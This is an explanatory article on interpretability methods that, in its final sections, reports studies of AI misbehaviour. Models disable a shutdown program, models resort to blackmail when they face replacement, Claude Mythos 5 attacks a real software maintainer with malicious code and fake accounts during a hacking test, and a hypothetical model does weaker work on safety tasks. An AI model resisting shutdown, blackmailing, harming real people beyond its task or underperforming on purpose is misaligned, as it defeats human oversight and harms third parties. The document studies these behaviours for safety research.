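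McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer might store the points in a queue and another in a linked list, but both would be carrying out breadth-first search. By this argument, Clock and Pizza can be different ways of carrying out the same general plan, and Zhong and colleagues could still be right that the two algorithms use different steps.

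The general plan covers more networks because it makes fewer predictions. For example, it does not predict whether a network with only one circle would fail on 0 + 6. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports a multidimensional version of the plan in networks that learned a related family of groups.

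Much of the same team also made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally, and that networks with fixed and ordinary attention use the same mechanism. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

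where φ and ψ, the phases, determine which values of a and b produce the largest input. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the neurons receive only the sum of the two points, and the possible inputs fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs spread over the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. In neither case do they form the circle that the Clock algorithm requires.

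The most direct evidence comes from the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a group of neurons with the same frequency in each network and found that the inputs to both groups formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each type, and the phases matched nearly as well with ordinary attention as with fixed attention.

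They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100. Neither measure always separated the two types of network. But the averages differed clearly, especially for gradient symmetricity, which needs explaining if both types use exactly the same mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the difference to phases that match less closely in networks with ordinary attention. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in these networks respond directly to a + b, as the Clock algorithm would produce.

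The example of a Clock network was therefore mostly not a Clock, at least in the neurons they examined. This does not show that the two types of network are the same. Networks with ordinary attention may be mostly Pizza with a little Clock, which would make this another mixture. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### When two explanations are rivals

Two explanations are rivals only if they cannot both be true. They have to be about the same network, because different networks can learn different algorithms, such as Pizza and Clock. They also have to be about the same inputs, because a model can find the first pair in a list by position and a middle pair by name.

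The third requirement is that the rivals have the same level of description, so that they explain the same part of the process in similar detail. A network with fixed attention can illustrate three levels. The remainder account describes the network's overall plan, Pizza describes the steps at each frequency, and Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons double an angle. They showed that the sum of the neurons' outputs approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. In their main network, the approximation error was 3 to 5%.

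| Level | Explanation | A rival at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | Several frequencies together narrow down the answer | The network memorises every sum |
| Steps at one frequency | Average the two points, then double the angle | Multiply the coordinates of the two points |
| Work of the neurons | Many neurons approximate an area | Four absolute values approximate the doubled angle |

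All the explanations in the middle column could be true of the same network. An experiment can support Pizza over Clock without being evidence against the remainder account. Evidence for the remainder account also does not show that Pizza and Clock are the same.

Two explanations can meet all three requirements and still both be true if each describes only part of what happens. For example, "the model finds the answer by position" and "the model finds the answer by name" conflict only if one of them is meant to be the whole explanation. A researcher can add "both" to the list of hypotheses, or measure how much each mechanism contributes.

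The sum 0 + 6 could provide such a measurement. Suppose a network with a single circle adds half the Clock logit to half the Pizza logit. Its logit for 6 would be 1 when the input is 3 + 3 and 0.5 when it is 0 + 6. A researcher choosing only between Clock and Pizza would see a peak at 6 for 0 + 6 and conclude that the network uses Clock. Comparing the two logits could show that Clock supplies half of the signal. The researcher would first have to remove any response at twice the frequency, since Yip and colleagues showed that a Pizza network can use that response to produce a peak at 6 as well.

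## Chance, artefacts and rivals that tests cannot separate

Clock and Pizza both describe networks that have learned to add. But interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing, and an experiment can create the effect it seems to reveal. A researcher can list these possibilities as rivals and test them. Rivals that predict the same result in every available test are harder to deal with.

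### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A brain scan covers so many spots that some will match by luck, and the analysis had not corrected for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They propose this test:

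1. Apply an interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each of them, training a new probe each time.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

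If training made no difference, p would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained probes to tell positive from negative reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The trained BERT's advantage over 20 random ones grew in the later layers, but the test could not distinguish it from them at any layer.

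Unlike the salmon result, this one is not due to luck. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can probably learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The information is there, but it comes from the text, not from anything BERT learned.

Some findings survived the test. When Méloux and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the probes still did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, though by a smaller margin than over guessing. Someone who tests many layers also has to correct for the number of tests, a step the salmon analysis lacked. The simplest correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

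What a researcher randomises determines which rival explanation the test can exclude. For probes that read the location of a place from its name, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained model's embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) and randomised the layers above them. This tests whether the trained layers add to the geographic information already in the embeddings, and they found that it had increased by the final layers. Shuffling the labels instead would only test whether the activations contain any information about location, and a BERT with random weights would probably pass that test.

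Random networks can also produce sparse autoencoder features that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both trained models and models with random weights. A language model explained each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the feature. The scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and random networks in the largest model, and differed more in the smallest models.

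For comparison, Heap and colleagues gave every token in a trained model a new random embedding each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to require little more than a consistent embedding for each token, which a random network also has.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied tokens. For example, one feature in a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", but the language model described it as nouns for people or things with authority over something. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. The average score does not show this difference, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing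 of value in trained models.

It is also useful to compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had discovered. The discovered circuits continue repeated text, finish a sentence with the right name, choose a year later than the one mentioned, and fill in the arguments of a Python function. The name and year circuits reproduced their model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The other two did better than random circuits 30% as large as the model, so luck is a poor explanation for any of the four.

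Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the performance of the model without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
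|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python arguments | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about half of the year circuit's connections did not make it less faithful. A circuit passes each of the first two tests if the data show no clear violation, so it might pass only because there was too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

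They also found that damage from an ablation can be misleading. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the name circuit or the year circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so the ablation method was at least partly responsible.

### Interventions that create or hide an effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to explain how a patch can switch on a normally dormant path. The network outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the number to the output.

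Suppose the input is 3, so the hidden units hold (3, 0, 3), and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching either of the others alone does nothing. But researchers often patch a direction that combines several units, using the formula

h(new) = h + (h′·v − h·v) v,

where h is the original activation, h′ is the one from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1. If v combines the first two units equally, it is (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the patched units hold (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is the result we would expect if v carried the number, although neither of its units does so in an ordinary run. The patch used the difference in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

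Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish a sentence about two people with the name that had appeared only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other one. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little, but their automatic search still found a direction in its activations that seemed to carry the signal. Patching this direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between logits.

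Two results suggested that something was wrong. First, patching the whole MLP, including that direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. Second, the researchers split the direction into a part that can affect the MLP's output and a part that cannot. If the MLP normally used the direction to send the signal, patching only the first part should have worked about as well as patching the whole direction, but it removed only 13.5% of the preference. A direction in the residual stream did much better on a similar check. Patching it reversed the preference, and patching one part alone had about nine-tenths of the full effect.

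Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the check may reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger helped develop the search method in question.

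The tiny network supports part of the reply. Makelov and colleagues point out that someone could describe its hidden units with rotated axes, so that v carries the number and the two other axes are disconnected and dormant. Nothing in the network makes the original axes the right ones. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

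How much the dispute matters depends on what a researcher claims. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer can use any direction that works reliably. Someone who claims that the MLP normally carries the signal needs more evidence, and splitting the direction is an easy way to get some.

Ablation can have the opposite problem of making an important part look unused. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a backup head adds nothing while the first is working but adds 3 when it isn't. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1, and ablating the backup alone has no effect. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much, yet ablating both lowers the logit by 4. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models in 2023 and called it the hydra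 effect.

A researcher can measure the first head's contribution by ablating it while holding the backup at its normal value. In this example, the logit would then fall by the full 4. Observing the backup in ordinary runs would also show whether it is compensating or redundant, because a compensating head becomes active only after the ablation, while a redundant one contributes all the time.

### Testing a whole explanation with causal scrubbing

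The checks above examine one part or direction at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation of the whole computation. It replaces activations in every way that should not harm the model's performance if the explanation is right.

Redwood Research gives the example of a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either number passed. Part C and the third number supposedly do not matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number greater than 3, so swapping in A's activation from the second input should make no difference. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works back from the output, makes all these replacements together, and repeats this for many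 random choices of input.

The result is a percentage, where 100% means the network's normal loss and 0% means the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Redwood Research tested the familiar account of how two attention heads continue A B C A B with C. In a small language model, on text where such repetition is likely to help, the account scored only 35%. A revised account, which allowed the second head to compare three consecutive tokens and added some other routes for information, scored 86%.

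Causal scrubbing tests one hypothesis at a time, and the scores are hard to compare when some hypotheses are more specific than others. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, two hypotheses that each combined two of three claims scored 88% and 84%, but the hypothesis that combined all three scored 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that claims nothing permits no replacements and would score 100%.

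Some wrong hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing. Suppose the network that adds x, y and z stores x and y separately in L1, but a researcher believes that L1 holds the sum x + y. For the input (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing can replace L1's activations with those from any input where x + y is also 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The network then computes 3 + 0 + 3 instead of 1 + 2 + 3 and still outputs 6. The false hypothesis gets a perfect score because the test checks only which inputs are interchangeable.

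The method also cannot separate features that always occur together in the data. In the imagined translation example, where every doctor in the data is male, either "doctor" or "male" would pass as the meaning of a neuron.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose one group of parts adds 5 to the right answer's lead over the alternatives and another subtracts 2, so the lead is 3. The hypothesis covers only the first group and describes it imperfectly, so scrubbing reduces that group's contribution to 3. Scrubbing also replaces the second group's activations with those from random inputs, which reduces its contribution to about zero. The lead is still about 3, so the hypothesis seems complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. An adversary who added the second group to the hypothesis would lower the lead to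 about 1 and expose the error.

One of the researchers who developed the method later became less confident about interpreting the scores, writing "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is mostly right but misses some minor factors, or that it is too incomplete to use. The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

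### When more data cannot help

Identifiability is whether the available evidence could in principle single out one explanation. Statisticians define it for a model with unknown parameters θ. The model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

For example, if scientists have only weighed two objects together and the scale always shows 7 kilograms, the objects could weigh 3 and 4 kilograms, or 2 and 5. Repeating that measurement won't determine the individual weights, so the scientists need to weigh one of the objects alone.

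In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues say, a researcher has to specify a set of questions about the network (including how often to ask each one), a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The questions can include what happens after an intervention. The average error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore.

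In the adding network, patching the whole of L1 cannot distinguish a stored sum from two stored digits, so a task is not identifiable if all its questions are about such patches. Adding questions about smaller parts of L1 could make the task identifiable without changing the network, so identifiability depends on the tests as well as the network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either.

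The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry them out. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions. In total, they could be matched to the network in 159 ways, not counting matches that were only narrower versions of others.

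Larger networks had more explanations. The researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained many networks of each size. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one described circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

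These numbers probably exaggerate how many mechanisms could be at work. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single harmless connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it matches different neurons. The circuit test is also lenient, because it checks whether a circuit can compute XOR by itself, not whether the full network relies on it. The matches with algorithms are better evidence because they passed intervention tests, but XOR has only four input combinations, so there were few interventions to try. When the researchers trained networks on up to four logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell.

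It is unclear how the problem changes in large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit. Nobody can run the same search on a language model, but the researchers reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

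In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that almost any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as necessary. Méloux and colleagues note that this includes random networks.

A lookup table shows roughly why. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a layer holds x + y, but the layer contains the inputs in a scrambled form. If every input produces different activations there, a table can list the value of x + y for each one. When the researcher intervenes to set the sum to 9, the table only has to provide activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist if the network can produce that answer at all. The match is then perfect because the table supplies both the sums and the activations.

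### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to restrict the mapping, for instance by allowing only directions in activation space. This prevents the mapping from doing the whole computation, but the restriction needs justification. If a network stores something in a more complicated form, a researcher who allows only directions has excluded the correct hypothesis. Simple mappings can also mislead, since the false signal in GPT-2's MLP came from a single direction.

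Researchers could also prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Random networks could help researchers decide how flexible a mapping should be. If a kind of mapping matches an algorithm to random networks as well as to the trained one, it is too flexible to be evidence of what the network learned.

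Another response is to add different kinds of evidence. An explanation that predicts the effect of patching might fail to predict a network's mistakes or its weights. Compact proofs favoured one explanation of the permutation networks in this way. Méloux and colleagues also recommend justifying whatever an explanation leaves out. If two routes each suffice to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them can be fully faithful, whichever one it is. Ablating the routes separately and then together would show that the network has both, so the two circuits are not real rivals. However, more kinds of evidence take more work, and there may be too little data to measure each one well.

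Researchers can also accept that several explanations are equally good. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of neural networks may sometimes be equivalent in the same way, and that it may be enough for an explanation to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they propose reporting the full range of explanations that fit the evidence, as scientists report a margin of error.

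This is reasonable if the explanations don't differ on anything the researcher needs to know. But explanations that fit all the tests so far can still lead to different predictions about new inputs. A researcher who wants to know how the translation model treats women in medicine, for example, cannot accept both "doctor" and "male" as the meaning of its neuron.

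## Rival explanations of why a model misbehaved

Researchers can explain a language model's misbehaviour by a motive, a belief or a misunderstanding. The same kinds of explanation compete when an employee stays at their desk during a fire alarm. The employee may want to finish a report, may think the alarm is a drill, or may have misread the rules about when to leave. All three explanations fit what the employee did, but they predict different behaviour once somebody announces that the fire is real. A motive here is a hypothesis about how the model's behaviour will change when its situation changes, so researchers can test it without deciding whether the model wants anything in the way people do.

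### Models that interfered with shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the program, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test.

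The models might have a drive to keep running, or a drive to finish whatever task they have started. Or they might be willing to obey but unable to tell which instruction comes first, since a model that shuts down cannot finish its problems. If only one of these explanations is true, it should produce one of these patterns:

| Change to the test | Strong drive to keep running | Strong drive to finish the task | Conflicting instructions |
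|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown comes first | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance ends |
| Add that a newer model will replace this one | Resistance rises | No change | No change |
| Ask for shutdown after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance ends | Resistance ends |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made all three changes in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model requested problems one at a time and submitted all its answers at the end. With the third problem, it received a notice that its next request would shut down the machine. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. A model that first looked around or tried to save its answers therefore failed, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

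| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and neither resisted. These results are evidence against a strong drive to keep running, and against a drive to finish tasks that is too strong for any instruction to overrule. The true rate of resistance may still not be exactly zero, because a rate of 0.3% would produce no resistance in 1,000 runs about 5% of the time.

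Gemini's written reasoning also suggested a misunderstanding. In runs where it received the advance instruction but did not comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

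### Clear instructions that did not work

Palisade had already tried to remove the conflict, with less success. In its most emphatic prompt, it told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models often disabled the shutdown program anyway. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs after Palisade told it to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task.

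Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own test and confirmed that they worked less well than their own prompt. One difference is that their prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. That mistake could explain some failures under their strict definition, but not why a model would disable the program.

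Another of Palisade's results counts against the idea that the models were just unsure which instructions took priority. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. When the instruction to allow shutdown came from the user, models often explained that they had ignored it to follow the developer. Palisade then moved it to the developer's instructions, which should have made the models more likely to obey it, but they disabled the program more often. This contradicts their explanation for disobeying, and Palisade suspected that they had made it up afterwards.

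Palisade also looked for a survival motive by warning models that this was their only copy and "you will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. A mild preference for survival could explain both this rise and the 100% compliance of models that expected a newer model to replace them, although the two results seem to conflict. Suppose the warning multiplies the odds of resistance by four. A model that resists in 20% of runs has odds of 1 to 4, and the warning raises these to 1 to 1, or 50%. If clear instructions have already reduced resistance to one run in 10,000, the warning raises it to only about four in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 runs would probably find no resistance.

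The warning may also remind the model of stories in which an AI fights for its life, or suggest that the user would lose something valuable. Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

A commenter on Palisade's post suggested that the models act as if a hidden grader will score them when they finish, as happens in much of their training. The commenter wrote a prompt in which the model earns points for shutting down once it receives the notice. Adding a line like "you will never run again" to this prompt did not noticeably increase resistance.

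These tests rule out a drive to keep running that overrides clear instructions, at least for the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied. A mild preference for survival remains possible, because neither team could have detected it once instructions had eliminated resistance. Conflicting instructions alone cannot explain the results, since Palisade stated plainly which instruction took priority and some models still resisted. A weaker version of that explanation could still be true, in which small differences in wording decide whether a model follows a clear instruction. A drive to finish tasks also fits most of the results, provided that a well-worded instruction can override it.

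The two teams disagree less than this exchange might suggest. A Palisade researcher wrote in the discussion of the team's post that a survival drive is mostly not a good explanation, and later agreed with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour.

Palisade published further results in September 2025. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the models that resisted included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as well as o3. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this as evidence that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Resistance during a maths test also doesn't show that future systems would resist when the consequences are catastrophic.

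### Self-preservation as a means to an end

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what self-preservation means. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one commenter argued that finishing a task gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown, as people who worry about AI have long predicted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve while running, so systems with very different goals might all resist shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. On this view, a drive to finish tasks causes self-preservation, so the two are not rival explanations.

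One of the post's authors replied that the results show only that a model may avoid shutdown to complete its current task. The author thought this would be a much easier problem than a model with lasting goals of its own if developers could prevent it by stating that shutdown always comes first. The commenter expected such instructions to fix individual cases but not to prevent other harmful ways of pursuing a goal.

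One person proposed a test in which the prompt would say only that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent. They expected the model to keep resisting shutdown because the prompt did not mention it. A defender of the ambiguity explanation also expected resistance, but because the model would not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. The test could not have settled their argument, because both sides predicted the same result.

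A better test of self-preservation would leave the model without a task to protect. Another commenter cited an Anthropic study in which models learned that a system with the same goals would replace them. Most still resorted to blackmail, even without an assigned goal. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup, but could not tell how much each contributed.

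Neither shutdown study used probes or steering (changing activations along a direction to alter what a model does), and Palisade could not read the OpenAI models' reasoning. One commenter suggested looking for an "avoid shutdown" direction and checking whether activations move along it when the prompt changes. Such a direction might only reflect the topic of shutdown, so researchers would have to check that activations move along it less when somebody else's computer is about to shut down.

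Steering could then help separate the motives. If the model resists to finish its task, weakening a direction that represents the task's importance should reduce resistance, while weakening one for self-preservation should have little effect. Probes might also detect a mild preference that never affects behaviour under clear instructions, though detecting it would not show that the model uses it.

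### An attack on a target that the model called simulated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no real-world harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

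Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have made an honest mistake. It might have concluded that they were characters because that made the attack acceptable (motivated reasoning). Or it might have been willing to attack whether or not they were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the honest-mistake explanation by changing the information the model had. Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step of the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited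 summary in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, the attack rate should have fallen as the answers changed, but it stayed the same. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued in all 25 runs. This result is strong evidence against a large drop, although the sample is small and a true rate of 89% would produce 25 out of 25 about 5% of the time.

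When the researchers added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. They had already stated in one of the 16 clarifications that the maintainer was not an authorised target, which should have made the order unnecessary, so the model seems to have responded much more to the order than to the facts.

The test assumes that the model's answers reflect what it believes while it works. To check this, the researchers returned to the 25 runs with all the clarifications and questioned the model after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model assessed the new information in each run and found evidence against a connection to the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a connection in one. Mythos 5 may therefore have acted on a false belief after all, but it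 did not form that belief from the evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues think motivated reasoning is the likely explanation. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers commonly have such files too, so the file is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Mythos 5 used more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which suggests that a lack of capability doesn't fully explain them.

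A fixed tendency to suspect simulations would also produce errors in this direction. To distinguish it from motivated reasoning, researchers could give the model a task it can complete only if a particular person is real, such as getting help from an outside expert. If the reasoning is motivated, the errors should now favour "real", whereas a fixed tendency should still produce errors that favour "simulated". Alternatively, the model may have been trying to stay consistent with what it had already written, which could explain why the errors increased during the attack.

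Motivated reasoning may also be only part of the explanation. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model did not visibly justify the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), which covers both the AISI incident and incidents in Anthropic's own testing, treats motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as separate problems, alongside the company's failures of operational security. Anthropic again found biased reasoning in a later study of its own incidents, so the finding is less likely to depend on something peculiar to AISI's test, though two studies of the same models could share a mistaken interpretation.

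### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1% or less for three newer Claude models: Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The newer models might be better aligned, or better at recognising an alignment test. They said they suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI says it cannot confidently separate the two explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

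A model can also have a low attack rate because attacking seems difficult, which is less reassuring than if it objected to the attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver the code, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might behave differently if attacking were easier.

AISI's investigation used the models' written reasoning, answers to questions and behaviour, but not probes or steering. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning and answers are hard to verify because they come from the models under investigation. A probe that distinguishes real people from simulated ones could show whether Mythos 5 represents the maintainer differently when attacking and when answering questions. The probe would first need testing in other role-play settings, because truth probes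 can respond to whatever the context calls for.

If the probe worked, researchers could steer the model towards "real" during an attack. If the attacks stopped, that would support the view that they depended on a false belief. If they continued, that would suggest that the model was willing to harm real people. For the newer models, researchers could weaken the representation of being tested. If the attack rate rose, and the same amount of steering in an unrelated direction did not raise it, that would suggest that awareness of the test had been keeping the rate low.

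### Doubts that accompany weaker work

Changing a prompt can also show that how a task is described affects a model without showing why. Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks when the prompt describes them as safety research than when it describes matched tasks as research to make models more capable. The model also voices more ethical doubts in the runs where its work is worse.

The matching makes it unlikely that the safety tasks are just harder to program, but it does not show why the description matters. The doubts might make the model try less hard. The safety description might also cause the doubts and the weaker work separately, for instance by making the model suspect a test. Or the model might run into difficulties and then find ethical reasons to stop. An association between doubts and poor work is consistent with all three explanations.

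Researchers could vary the description and the ethical content independently. One version would present harmless work as safety research, and another would present ethically troubling work as capabilities research. If ethical doubts are the cause, performance should fall on troubling work under either description. If the safety description alone is enough, performance should also fall on harmless work with that description.

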